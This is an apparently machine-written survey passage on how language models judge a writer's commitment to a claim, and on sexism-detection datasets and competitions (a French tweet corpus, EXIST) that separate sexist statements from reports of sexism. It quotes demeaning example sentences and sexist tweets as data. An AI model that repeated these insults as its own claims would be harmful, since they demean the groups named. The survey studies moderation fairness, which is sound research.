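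Commitment applies to claims, while use and mention apply to words, so commitment helps with the paraphrases that Wilson's definition of mention handles badly. If a woman writes "he told me my family are no better than rats", it may be unclear whether she is mentioning his words, but she obviously isn't presenting the claim as her own. A writer can also mention a word while being fully committed to a claim, as in "'thieves' is the right word for valley people". Some abuse contains no claim to be committed to, such as "Get lost, vermin", which is an order with an insulting name attached.

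Commitment differs from truth, since people are often committed to false claims. It also differs from stance, which is the writer's approval or disapproval. For example, "Valley people steal, and in their place I would too" commits the writer to the demeaning claim but expresses some sympathy.

### One claim in eleven sentences

| Sentence | The writer's commitment to the claim |
|---|---|
| My boss knows that valley people are thieves. | Committed |
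| My boss doesn't know that valley people are thieves. | Committed |
| Does my boss know that valley people are thieves? | Committed, less firmly |
| If my boss knows that valley people are thieves, he'll lock the shed. | Committed, less firmly |
| My boss says that valley people are thieves. | None |
| My boss didn't say that valley people are thieves. | None |
| If my boss says that valley people are thieves, I'll resign. | None |
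| My boss thinks that valley people are thieves. | None, perhaps some doubt |
| Does my boss think that valley people are thieves? | None |
| I think that valley people are thieves. | Committed, less firmly |
| I don't think that valley people are thieves. | Committed to the opposite |

The clause after a factive verb such as "know" normally counts as true even when the verb is negated, so the second sentence is as demeaning as the first. "Say" and "think" are non-factive, because people can say and think false things. The last sentence literally means only that the writer doesn't have a certain thought, but readers take it to mean that valley people aren't thieves, an inference linguists call neg-raising.

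"Thinks" often hints that the thinker is wrong. *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2021) uses its own title as an example, since a reader infers that he probably doesn't know better. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in people and language models. In its stories, John puts a book in one place and someone else moves it. People and models were more likely to name the old place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the".

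Linguists summarise a verb's behaviour in a signature, with one symbol for the plain sentence and one for the negated sentence. The symbol is + if the sentence implies that the clause after the verb is true, − if it implies that the clause is false, and 0 if it implies neither. "Know that" is +/+ and "believe that" is 0/0. "Manage to" is +/−, because someone who managed to stay on a horse stayed on it and someone who didn't manage to fell off. The grammar around the verb also matters, since "forget that" is +/+ but "forget to" is −/+. Signatures are defaults that questions and conditionals can cancel. Jiang and de Marneffe cite the observation that "realize" implies its clause under negation but not in "If I realize later that I have not told the truth".

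### How people rate commitment

FactBank, a 2009 collection of annotated news text, records whether the writer presents each event as having happened. Annotators with linguistic training judged this from the wording of the sentence, ignoring world knowledge and the surrounding text. Later researchers converted FactBank's categories to a scale from −3 (the event didn't happen) through 0 (unknown) to +3 (it happened). One sentence describes helicopters "trying to locate people stranded without food". "Trying" and "stranded" score +3, but "locate" scores 0 because the helicopters may not find anyone.

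CommitmentBank (2019) contains passages from newspapers, fiction and conversations. Each passage has a clause under a negation, a question, a conditional or a modal verb such as "might". At least eight people rated each passage on the same scale, and its score is the average of their ratings.

The choice of annotators matters most for reported speech. FactBank's experts gave 0 to an event that someone merely says happened. When other researchers had untrained crowdworkers re-annotate part of the collection, the crowdworkers often rated such events as factual, presumably because they trusted the speaker. By the experts' rule, "My boss says that valley people are thieves" scores 0. A crowdworker who trusts the boss might give it 2, and a model trained on that rating would learn that the writer is fairly committed to the claim.

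### What BERT learns from the ratings

Jiang and de Marneffe trained the larger BERT on seven such datasets. BERT processes the sentence, and a small added component combines the last-layer vectors of the words that describe the event into one vector. A two-layer network turns this vector into a predicted rating. Training minimises a loss based on the error e, the gap between the predicted and actual rating. The loss is e²/2 when |e| is below 1 and |e| − 1/2 otherwise, so an error of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.125 and an error of 2 gives a loss of 1.5. Because the loss grows only linearly for large errors, a few odd labels can't dominate the training.

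The table gives results for a version in which all the datasets share one BERT but each has its own output network. The correlation r is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the ratings, and the mean error is in points on the scale.

| Dataset | Text | Events | r | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBank | News | 9,761 | 0.903 | 0.236 |
| UW | News | 13,644 | 0.865 | 0.351 |
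| MEANTIME | News | 1,395 | 0.491 | 0.319 |
| UDS-IH2 | Weblogs, emails, other web text | 27,289 | 0.853 | 0.766 |
| CommitmentBank | News, fiction, conversation | 556 | 0.890 | 0.617 |
| RP | Short sentences and their negations | 2,508 | 0.870 | 0.608 |
| MegaVeridicality | Artificial sentences about "something" | 5,026 | 0.857 | 0.533 |

Most of these scores are high. MEANTIME has a low correlation but a small error because most of its events are rated +3, which leaves little variation to predict. The scores for CommitmentBank and RP are somewhat inflated because Jiang and de Marneffe left out sentences on which the annotators disagreed. One excluded sentence, about white ethnics no longer dominating city life, had ratings of −3, 1.5 and 3.

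The scores fell on datasets that BERT had not been trained on. BERT trained only on the first four datasets reached a correlation of 0.59 on CommitmentBank and 0.60 on MegaVeridicality. A program of handwritten rules had scored 0.50 on CommitmentBank, and a much smaller neural network from 2018 had scored 0.64 on MegaVeridicality. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa changed little.

Trained on the same kind of sentence, BERT learned many of the patterns in the list above. On CommitmentBank it correctly predicted most cases of neg-raising, which make up 58% of the sentences with negation. It also learned that clauses under factive verbs tend to be factual, that clauses after "do you think that" usually get a rating near 0, and that "I think it went to Lockheed, didn't it?" leans towards yes.

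Jiang and de Marneffe suspected that BERT had learned little beyond such patterns. To check, they worked out a usual reading for each test sentence. For CommitmentBank, this was the average rating of the training sentences with the same verb in the same setting, such as "think" under negation. In all six datasets they analysed, BERT's errors tended to be larger the further the true rating was from the usual reading.

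For example, one sentence in RP begins "I was convinced that they would fetch up at the house in Soho" and continues "but it appears I was mistaken". The annotators rated the event −2, but BERT predicted 0.98, close to its average of 1.05 for "convinced" without negation, as if the second half weren't there. The same error would be serious in a harm filter. Someone who writes "I was convinced that valley people were thieves, but I was mistaken" is admitting a past prejudice, and the filter would treat it as current.

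BERT also over-applied neg-raising. In one conversation, a speaker asks "are you saying you don't think anything should be done". The annotators gave the clause "anything should be done" a 0 because the speaker is asking a question. BERT predicted −1.73, as if the speaker had denied it.

The researchers then sorted the worst tenth of the errors in two datasets by the kind of reasoning needed to answer correctly. In CommitmentBank, 34 of 55 errors needed information from the surrounding text. RP has hardly any surrounding text. Its largest group of errors, 88 of 250, came from sentences in which the verb had its standard meaning but BERT had seen mixed ratings for that verb in training. Another 33 looked like annotator mistakes.

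One of the errors involves a demeaning claim, in a sentence saying that the columnist Mike Royko "did not write that Mexico was a useless country". Taken literally, the sentence gives no information about whether Mexico is useless, and BERT's prediction of −0.3 was close to neutral. The annotators, however, rated the claim as false. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute this to the claim's low plausibility, so the rating partly measures what the annotators thought of Mexico. Annotators with a lower opinion of the country might have rated the same sentence differently, which is a problem for anyone using such ratings on demeaning claims.

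### Negation and the verb's own meaning

A filter that ignores "not" would treat "valley people are not thieves" as an insult. The first tests suggested that BERT does ignore it. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) had BERT fill in the last word of 18 sentences like "A robin is a ___" and their negations. BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in every plain sentence but in none of the negated ones. For "A robin is not a ___", it still gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree". It did much better on negated sentences that someone might plausibly write. The true completion got the higher probability in 87.5% of these with the smaller version of BERT and 100% with the larger, but those percentages are probably based on only eight sentences.

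Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on over 40,000 facts. BERT's first choice for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" was "fly". In the largest group of facts, the larger BERT model gave the same first choice with and without the negation 45% of the time.

Ettinger's 18 pairs made BERT look less responsive to negation than it is. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, built two sets of about 750 pairs each. Adding "not" changed the larger BERT's first choice in 53.5% of the pairs in one set and 40.3% in the other, compared with 33.3% of Ettinger's pairs. This is evidence that BERT responds to "not", but a changed answer can still be wrong, so it isn't evidence that BERT understands the word.

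All these tests used BERT before fine-tuning, when it had only learned to predict missing words. People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, so BERT had few such sentences to learn from. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT from scratch on invented sentences of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad". For combinations it had not seen, it filled in only about 20% of the blanks correctly. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. Labels can therefore teach BERT to use "not", at least in sentences of four words. Following a negation through a long post is harder, and BERT had trouble with "are you saying you don't think" even after fine-tuning.

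Before fine-tuning, BERT already partly represents the difference between verbs that imply their clause and verbs that don't. "Jo didn't remember to leave" means that Jo stayed, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" suggests that Jo left. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes to predict factuality ratings from the vector of the event word alone, here "leave" or "leaving". The best layer of the larger BERT gave a correlation of 0.76, almost as high as the 0.77 of the best specialised system without such pretraining. Vectors that are the same in every sentence gave 0.50, so the difference must come from context. The middle layers of transformers were generally the most useful across all their tasks, but this doesn't show which layers represent commitment.

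### Who is committed to what

The writer and the people in a text can be committed to different claims, and telling these commitments apart is essential for reports of harm. FactBank labels both. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the writer is committed to the claim that the company said this, and the company is committed to the claim that it is phasing out the routers. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) used a fine-tuned encoder to mark the events, then gave seven generative models the annotation rules and asked them who was committed to which events. The best F1 was 78.9 for the writer's commitments (OpenAI's o1) and 25.3 for those of people mentioned in the text (DeepSeek R1).

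The second score understates how well R1 judges commitment, because an answer counted as correct only if the source, the event and the degree of commitment all matched. Of the 326 errors, only 53 were about the degree, and 150 were about which words count as events. The other 123 had the wrong source, often the author instead of the person quoted. If someone posted about being insulted, that mistake would attribute the insult to them.

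An easier test is to tell a model that someone believes something, then ask whether that person believes it. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, gave 24 models statements such as "I believe that X" and asked whether the speaker believes X. The correct answer is always yes. GPT-4o got 98.2% right when X was true and 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, says that if he tells ChatGPT he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth.

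The models did far better with statements like "Mary believes that X". Those released since May 2024 acknowledged 95% of false beliefs in the third person but 62.6% in the first. Most reports of harm attribute the demeaning claim to someone else, so the third-person figure is more relevant, and it's reassuring.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the cause of the first-person errors by testing ten newer or smaller open models with 18 expressions in place of "believe". With "I vaguely remember that X", accuracy was 50 points higher when X was true. With "I seriously doubt that X", it was 14 points higher when X was false. Both differences would be expected if the models were checking whether X was true instead of answering the question. An instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3%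 to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions, so the models could mostly do the task but had been doing a different one.

A harm filter could make the same kind of mistake by judging whether a claim is demeaning instead of whether the writer makes it. The reasons MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave for flagging quoted denunciations, described earlier, fit this explanation. But Nguyen and Salim's material contains no abuse, so the parallel is only a guess. Their expressions did include "I was told that", which is how many targets begin their accounts. It belongs to a group of expressions for which the models did clearly worse on false claims.

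### Saying the words without meaning them

Commitment depends on what the speaker is doing as well as on the words. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 generative models on a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something presents it as one's belief. The oddity disappears if the speaker is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding the second half as a comment.

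The models mostly made this distinction. With step-by-step reasoning on, the worksheet story raised their acceptance of such sentences as sensible by an average of 53 percentage points. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 points, so the story didn't simply make the models more lenient. Much like the pupil with the worksheet, a target who reads out a threatening message and adds "I don't believe a word of it" isn't committed to what the message says.

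Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models worked this out from the speaker's situation. They asked each model what a speaker could say in various states of mind, and separately which states of mind a speaker could be in after saying each sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. Some models also mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, so they had probably recognised a textbook example and recalled the rule for it. They couldn't do the same with a post about an insult on a bus, which isn't a textbook example.

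In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) searched three generative models for where they keep a character's belief apart from the facts. The models read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and had to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". A small set of directions in the models' vectors held the colour. When the researchers replaced the values along these directions with those from a sentence about another colour, the answer changed to that colour whether the question was about Anna's belief or reality, so these directions don't mark the colour as a belief.

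A different set of directions, at the position of the question, controls whether the model answers with Anna's colour or the real one. If models handle demeaning claims in the same way, a researcher who probes the vector for "thieves" might look in the wrong place for the information about whose claim it is, even if the model answers correctly when asked. However, the experiment used only a few sentence templates, and its sentences about cups and colours are very different from abusive posts.

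### From commitment to approval

Suppose a model predicted commitment perfectly. The case for using it to separate harmful statements from reports of harm would run as follows:

1. The model can tell whether a writer presents a demeaning claim as true.
2. People who make harmful statements present such a claim as true, and people who report harm do not.
3. So the model can tell harmful statements from reports of harm.

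The experiments above all concern the first step. The second step assumes that a writer who doesn't vouch for a demeaning claim doesn't approve of it either, which is false. A counterexample is the post "My boss told the new girl that valley people are thieves. I laughed so hard, I love this man." The writer is committed to the boss having said this and to having enjoyed it, but may not care whether valley people steal, and a perfectly accurate commitment score for that claim would be 0. The score would also be 0 for "My boss told me that valley people are thieves. I went and cried in the car."

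People sometimes laugh at insults they know to be false, so the writer's laughter doesn't show that they believe the claim. Some crowdworkers would probably still take the laughter as agreement and rate the claim above 0, but they would be measuring stance rather than commitment.

The assumption also fails in the other direction. The writer of "My father told me every day that I was stupid, and I still think he was right" is committed to a demeaning claim, but she is the target of the insult and is reporting what happened to her. A filter that flagged writers for being committed to such claims would flag her and miss the person who laughed.

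None of the seven datasets that Jiang and de Marneffe used has labels for approval, so training on them doesn't teach a model to recognize it. Testing whether a filter recognizes approval would require pairs like the two posts about the boss, in which the reported claim and the writer's commitment to it are the same and only the writer's attitude differs.

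## Direct statements, reports and condemnations

Researchers can also separate posts like the two about the boss by whether the writer is attacking someone, reporting what happened or condemning it. They label the message as a whole, not a single word or claim in it. Most of this work concerns sexism, perhaps because so many women have posted accounts of it since the #MeToo movement of late 2017.

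### Three ways to assert something sexist

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in 1962 that people do things by speaking. They can use the same content to assert something ("Paul is cleaning his room"), to ask a question or to give an order, and each has a different effect on the listener. Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020), in *He said “who’s gonna take care of your children when you are…”*, applied this idea to French tweets. They divided assertions with sexist content into three kinds:

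- Directed assertions address their target, usually as "you". One writer tells a woman that he'll never agree with her about football because she is a woman.
- Descriptive assertions talk about a woman, or women in general, to other people. One tweet reasons that women love housework, so Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of Paris, should clean the streets herself.
- Reported assertions tell of sexism that someone experienced, or denounce it. In one, a woman's boss asks her who will cook for her husband while she's away.

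Chiril and colleagues rank directed assertions, descriptive assertions and reports by their effect on the woman who reads them. The writer of a directed assertion demands that she accept the insult as true, while the writer of a descriptive one does not. She is only a witness to a report, because its writer doesn't vouch for the content and often disapproves of it. They conclude that only directed and descriptive assertions are really sexist. In a companion paper, *An Annotated Corpus for Sexism Detection in French Tweets* (2020), they add that moderators must not treat reports as sexist.

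For quoted remarks, this is the same argument from speaker commitment. It fits reports of deeds less well. In another of their examples, a woman dozes off on the metro and wakes to find the hand of the man beside her on her thigh. She isn't repeating anyone's claim, and she is fully committed to what she says. Her tweet is harmless because she is reporting harassment rather than committing it, and her commitment to the content doesn't change that.

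The argument also doesn't cover the colleague who laughed at the boss's insult. Chiril and colleagues write that disapproval "may emerge" from a report, but they don't explain how to label a report that conveys approval. The colleague's post has the form of a report, but the colleague wrote it to enjoy the insult and pass it on.

### The French experiment

The researchers collected about 205,000 tweets from October 2017 to May 2018. They searched for words such as "woman" and "pregnant", for the names of politicians, and for hashtags women used to share their experiences, such as #balancetonporc ("squeal on your pig"). About 70,000 of the tweets had one of these hashtags.

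Five students of communication and gender labelled part of the collection. To measure their agreement, Chiril and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two people agree on 86% of tweets and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is (0.86 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.72. On 1,000 tweets that all five students labelled, the average kappa was 0.72 for whether a tweet had sexist content and 0.71 when they also had to choose the kind of content. Telling reports from sexist statements therefore seems to have added little difficulty. The researchers then removed 1,053 tweets that nobody could judge from the text alone, leaving 11,834.

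| Class | Tweets | Share of all tweets | Tweets in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 45 | 0.4% | 7 |
| Descriptive | 780 | 6.6% | 181 |
| Reported | 3,222 | 27.2% | 663 |
| No sexist content | 7,787 | 65.8% | 1,532 |

Only 1.12% of the tweets with sexist content were directed assertions, far too few to train a model on, so Chiril and colleagues merged them with descriptive assertions into a single class of sexist statements. Reports outnumber these statements by almost four to one. That ratio is surely due largely to the search for hashtags, so it is not a reliable estimate for French Twitter as a whole.

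A model might also learn to identify reports by hashtags such as #balancetonporc and learn little else about reporting. Chiril and colleagues list hashtags among the clues to a report. They found the hashtags about equally often in tweets with and without sexist content, but most of the tweets with sexist content were reports, so this comparison doesn't show whether the hashtags separate reports from sexist statements.

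Researchers fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to sort tweets into three classes: sexist statements, reports of sexism, and tweets without sexist content. Each row of this table adds something to the version above it.

| Version | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.714 | 0.540 |
| Titles in place of links, descriptions in place of emojis | 0.726 | 0.567 |
| Linguistic features, such as reporting verbs and pronouns | 0.754 | 0.588 |
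| One tag in place of all words for public places | 0.769 | 0.655 |

The last step brought the largest gain. The researchers listed about 170 words and phrases for places, such as "metro", "street" and "office", and replaced each with the same general tag. People who report harassment often mention where it happened, but any single place is rare in the data. With a shared tag, BERT could learn one pattern from all the examples. Other replacements also helped, including tags for first names and for stereotyped words like "dress". The researchers seem to have chosen the best version by its score on the test tweets, so 0.655 is probably slightly too high.

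The place tag may well be a shortcut. A sexist statement can mention a place too, as in "Saw a woman trying to park outside the office, they should all stay at home". The test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets, so the experiment can't show whether the model would mistake such a post for a report.

The best version did much better on some classes than on others.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
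|---|---|---|---|
| No sexist content | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Reports | 0.633 | 0.703 | 0.666 |
| Sexist statements | 0.532 | 0.392 | 0.452 |

The error that matters most is taking a report for a sexist statement, and these figures limit how often the model could have made it. A recall of 0.392 means that the model found about 74 of the 188 sexist statements in the test set, and a precision of 0.532 means that it put about 65 other tweets in the same class. So it mistook at most 65 of the 663 reports for sexist statements, or one in ten. It failed to recognise about 197 reports, but it put at least 130 of those in the class without sexist content, which moderators would leave up. A platform that deleted only the tweets this model classified as sexist statements would rarely silence women who report sexism, but it would leave up six in ten of the statements it wanted to remove. Chiril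 and colleagues suggest that the model had too few examples of sexist statements to learn from.

They also read through the errors. Some were jokes, like a pun on "hysterical" about the writer's wife. Some relied on innuendo, like a remark about what a woman did "under the desk" to get on television. They don't say how common each kind was.

Many of the misclassified reports had no reporting verb or quotation marks. One writer asks whether the politician Ségolène Royal is driving them all crazy, then quotes another politician by giving his name, a colon and his remark that her blue robe reminds him of his cleaning lady. A French reader would recognise the colon as how newspapers quote people. The model also missed ironic denunciations. One tweet urges the French to stay united around a "national hero" and mentions in passing his Swiss bank accounts and closeness to #balancetonporc. These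 errors suggest that the model relies rather heavily on explicit signs of reporting, although this is only an impression without counts.

### The score of 0.942

Chiril and colleagues also tried a cascade of two models. The first flags tweets with any sexist content, and the second picks out the reports among the flagged tweets. They give the cascade an F1 of 0.942 for reports, which looks like a large improvement on 0.666.

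The two scores measure different things. A report that the first model missed never reaches the second, so it doesn't lower the 0.942. The researchers' figures confirm this, since the cascade's F1 scores for the three classes (0.882, 0.942 and 0.791) average 0.872, but its overall score on the test is 0.717.

The first model finds 71.9% of the tweets with sexist content, and the second recognises 97.5% of the reports that reach it. If the first model finds reports as often as it finds other sexist content, the cascade recognises roughly 70% of all reports (0.719 × 0.975), about the same as the single three-class model's 70.3%.

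By the same calculation, the cascade finds 0.719 × 0.816 = 0.59 of the sexist statements, compared with 0.39 before. Averaging these estimates with the 0.855 for tweets without sexist content gives a recall of 0.71, close to the 0.709 that Chiril and colleagues report for the whole cascade. The cascade therefore improves on the single model, which scored 0.655 overall. The improvement probably comes from finding more sexist statements rather than from recognising more reports.

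### Labelling the author's purpose

EXIST is a yearly competition in which the organisers publish labelled posts and teams submit programs to classify new ones. It began in 2021, and in 2023 it added a task on the author's intention. The aim, according to Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of EXIST 2024*, is to separate sexism that takes place online from sexism that women suffer elsewhere and report online. The task has three labels for posts about sexism:

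- Direct: the author means to write something sexist or to incite sexism.
- Reported: the author tells of a sexist situation that a woman suffered, whether herself or someone else.
- Judgemental: the author condemns sexism, as in a tweet complaining that women still earn 25% less than men.

The EXIST organisers borrowed some examples from the French corpus. Their example of a direct message is a tweet saying that a woman needs love and a full fridge, and owes housework in return. Chiril and colleagues had classed the same tweet as descriptive because it doesn't address anyone. In EXIST, "direct" means that the message is itself sexist, whoever, if anyone, it addresses. EXIST also separates reports from condemnations, which the French corpus had put in one class.

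A label for purpose better handles the colleague who laughed, whose post would count as direct however faithfully it quotes the boss. But annotators then have to guess what the author intended, and purposes overlap, since most women who report sexism are also condemning it. Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues (2025), in *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*, print a few labelled tweets. Those labelled "reported" include a line from a book review about sexism in the lives of most women, and a Spanish tweet saying that the writer's province has a large gender gap. Neither describes a particular event, and it's hard to see how the second differs from the complaint about pay, which is supposed to be judgemental. A platform could tolerate that confusion, because it should leave up both kinds of post.

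Six people label each tweet, and the organisers record their disagreements in a soft label, which gives the share of people who chose each category. Suppose three people call a tweet reported, two call it judgemental and one calls it not sexist. Its soft label is then 0.50 reported, 0.33 judgemental and 0.17 not sexist, and a program scores well if it predicts similar proportions. The tweet also gets a hard label, "reported", because more than two people chose it. When the votes don't produce a hard label, the organisers leave the post out of the hard evaluation. Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026), in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026*, counted 835 such posts among the 3,984 memes in the 2026 training set. Scores on hard labels therefore leave out many of the posts that people found hardest to label.

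### How EXIST scores an answer

The official score is the Information Contrast Measure, or ICM. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of EXIST 2025*, define it for a program's answer s and the correct label g as

$$\mathrm{ICM}(s,g) = 2\,IC(s) + 2\,IC(g) - 3\,IC(s \cup g)$$

IC is information content, the negative base-2 logarithm of a label's share of the posts, so rare labels carry more information. The IC of two labels together is the sum of their ICs minus the IC of any category they share. "Reported" shares the category "sexist" with "direct" but shares no category with "not sexist".

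In an invented example, half of all posts are not sexist, a quarter are direct, an eighth are reported and an eighth are judgemental. "Not sexist" and the general category "sexist" each carry 1 bit of information, "direct" carries 2, and "reported" and "judgemental" carry 3 each. The possible answers for a post whose correct label is "reported" score as follows.

| Program's answer | Calculation | ICM |
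|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2×3 + 2×3 − 3×3 | 3 |
| Direct | 2×2 + 2×3 − 3×4 | −2 |
| Judgemental | 2×3 + 2×3 − 3×5 | −3 |
| Not sexist | 2×1 + 2×3 − 3×4 | −4 |

The organisers wanted a measure that penalises confusion between "sexist" and "not sexist" more than confusion between two kinds of sexist content. This suits someone who wants to find everything on Twitter related to sexism, but it ranks the errors in the wrong order for a moderator. Calling a report "not sexist" gets the lowest score in the table, although it would leave the woman's post up. The mildest of the three errors is calling it "direct", which would get her post deleted. A program can therefore have a high ICM and still treat reports unfairly.

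A normalised version of the formula gives a perfect output a score of 1 and a program that assigns no labels a score of 0. For soft labels, the organisers extended the formula to compare the shares of votes. Predicting an unusually high share for a label counts as more informative.

These are the best results on tweets in 2025. The yes-or-no task's F1 score is for the sexist class, and the intention score is a macro-F1 that includes tweets labelled not sexist.

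| Measure | Sexist content, yes or no | Author's intention |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised ICM, hard labels | 0.841 | 0.662 |
| F1, hard labels | 0.817 | 0.569 |
| Normalised ICM, soft labels | 0.670 | 0.465 |

Classifying intention was clearly harder. A program that always answered "not sexist" would have scored a normalised ICM of 0.191 on hard labels, and about a quarter of the 138 entries did no better.

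*Mario at EXIST 2025* (Tian, Trippas and Rizoiu, 2025) describes the system that ranked first on hard labels in both tasks. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small generative model, using LoRA. This method freezes each of the model's weight matrices W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it: W = W₀ + BA. They trained only 1.67% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would. Like the French cascade, their system first decides whether a tweet has sexist content and only then what the author intended, so a mistake in the first step carries over to the second.

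Two of their results suggest the system is less dependable than its first place implies. Its ICM for intention, before normalisation, was 0.594 in Spanish but 0.368 in English. Its F1 for intention was 0.752 on the tweets they used to check the model during development, but its macro-F1 in the competition was 0.569. They don't say how they averaged the 0.752, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. But the test tweets dated from August and September 2022, at least five months after the training tweets, and each was by a different author. The model may have learned patterns specific to certain months and topics that no longer held.

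On soft labels, the team GrootWatch came first in both tasks with a BERT model that also received information about the tweet's surroundings. The team NYCU-NLP entered one fine-tuned encoder system and two generative models that had seen no labelled examples. Plaza and colleagues note that the encoder system did best on most measures. The three macro-F1 scores for intention were 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25, and the two low scores presumably belong to the generative models.

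Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tried to give an encoder more explicit information about purpose. They had Llama 3.1 8B rate how well each of 132 adjectives described a tweet, then combined the ratings with vectors from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. The combination had a macro-F1 of 0.518 for intention, compared with 0.489 for XLM-RoBERTa alone. The two also differed in other ways, such as whether they used information about the annotators, so the adjectives may not account for all of the improvement. In a simpler model that used only the adjectives, "documenting" was among the ten that contributed most to the label "reported" but not among the ten for either of the other labels. "Reporting" and "recounting" were also among the 132 adjectives, but neither made the top ten.

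The leaderboard has only overall scores, so it doesn't show how often even the best program mistook a report for a direct statement. Because the competition hasn't used tweets since, nobody has compared the much stronger models of 2026 on this task in the same way.

### One post, several labels

EXIST's yes-or-no task labels a tweet as sexist if it "is sexist or describes or criticizes a sexist situation", so reports of sexism count as positive cases. One of the organisers' examples labelled "sexist" is a tweet in which a woman quotes her 13-year-old brother saying that she looks like a whore in her leather trousers.

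De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Beyond Binary Classification*. They labelled 828 Spanish-language videos from TikTok, YouTube Shorts and BitChute, a video site with little moderation, and put "reported sexism" and "counter-speech" under "non-sexist". The table applies each set of definitions to the sister's post and to the same words posted by the brother.

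| Labels | The brother posts his remark | The sister posts what he said |
|---|---|---|
| EXIST, yes or no | Sexist | Sexist |
| EXIST, intention | Direct | Reported |
| Chiril and colleagues | Sexist statement | Report |
| De Grazia and colleagues | Sexist | Non-sexist, reported sexism |

With the labels in the first row, the words "my brother, when he saw me" never change the correct answer. A model can reach a perfect score by recognising that a post has to do with sexism, and training does not require it to work out who said what. With the labels in the last row, the same insult needs two different answers, so the model has to use the attribution or a clue that appears with it, such as the word "me".

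The French experiment shows roughly how many reports a filter of the first kind would flag. In a yes-or-no version of the task, with reports counted as positive, the best model found 71.9% of the 851 test tweets with sexist content, or about 612. Only 188 of the 851 were sexist statements. Even if the model found all of these, the other 424 tweets it found were reports, so it flagged at least 64% of the 663 reports in the test. The three-class model mistook at most 10% of the reports for sexist statements. Both models were versions of BERT trained on the same tweets, and most of the gap comes from the difference in their labels.

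None of this makes EXIST's yes-or-no labels wrong, and they are useful for measuring how much people talk about sexism. The danger is that someone trains a model on them to predict "sexist" and uses it to delete posts.

Merging EXIST's yes-or-no labels with those of De Grazia and colleagues would train a model on contradictory answers. Researchers can avoid this with EXIST's tweets by using the intention labels to count only direct messages as sexist. Most datasets have no similar labels. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *SWSR*, listed 17 earlier datasets on sexism, misogyny and related abuse. Judging by the label names, only two distinguish reports from everything else. One is the French corpus, and the other marks whether a post recalls an experience of sexual harassment. The other datasets' label names don't show how annotators treated reports.

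EXIST has gradually dropped the "reported" label. When the organisers added memes in 2024, they left the label out for memes because they found hardly any of that kind. In 2025 they left it out for TikTok videos as well. EXIST 2026 has only memes and videos, so a post about sexism must be labelled either direct or judgemental.

Munisamy and colleagues describe the "judgemental" class as "implicit or ironic sexist intent", which nearly reverses the organisers' definition. They fine-tuned a version of XLM-RoBERTa on the text of the memes, without the pictures, and its F1 for this class was 0.071 on held-out memes. One meme it missed is about a family table where the father gets the biggest fried fish and the mother the smallest. Most annotators recognised it as a criticism of sexism, but the model classified it as not sexist. The more likely causes of the low score are the missing pictures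 and the small size of the class, which makes up 14% of the memes with a hard label. Their misreading of the label can't explain the score, since the model learned from the annotators' votes.

Leaving out the "reported" label makes sense for memes but is harder to defend for videos, where people often talk about their own lives. De Grazia and colleagues found such personal stories on both TikTok and YouTube Shorts, with more on TikTok. In one, a woman tells how a man gradually isolated her until she had lost her athletics team and her friends. She doesn't openly condemn him in the passage they quote. Annotators who had only EXIST's current labels would have to label her story "judgemental", "direct" or "not sexist".

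People also find these accounts hard to recognise. De Grazia and colleagues used six experienced annotators in two teams of three, and measured agreement with a version of kappa for more than two people. Kappa was between 0.67 and 0.85 for whether a video was sexist, but between 0.09 and 0.46 for whether it reported sexism. Kappa tends to be low for rare labels, which may explain part of the difference. The French students' 0.71 isn't directly comparable, because it covers all five of their options together. Still, a kappa of 0.09 is barely better than chance, and a model trained on such labels would have very little to learn from.

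## First-person testimony

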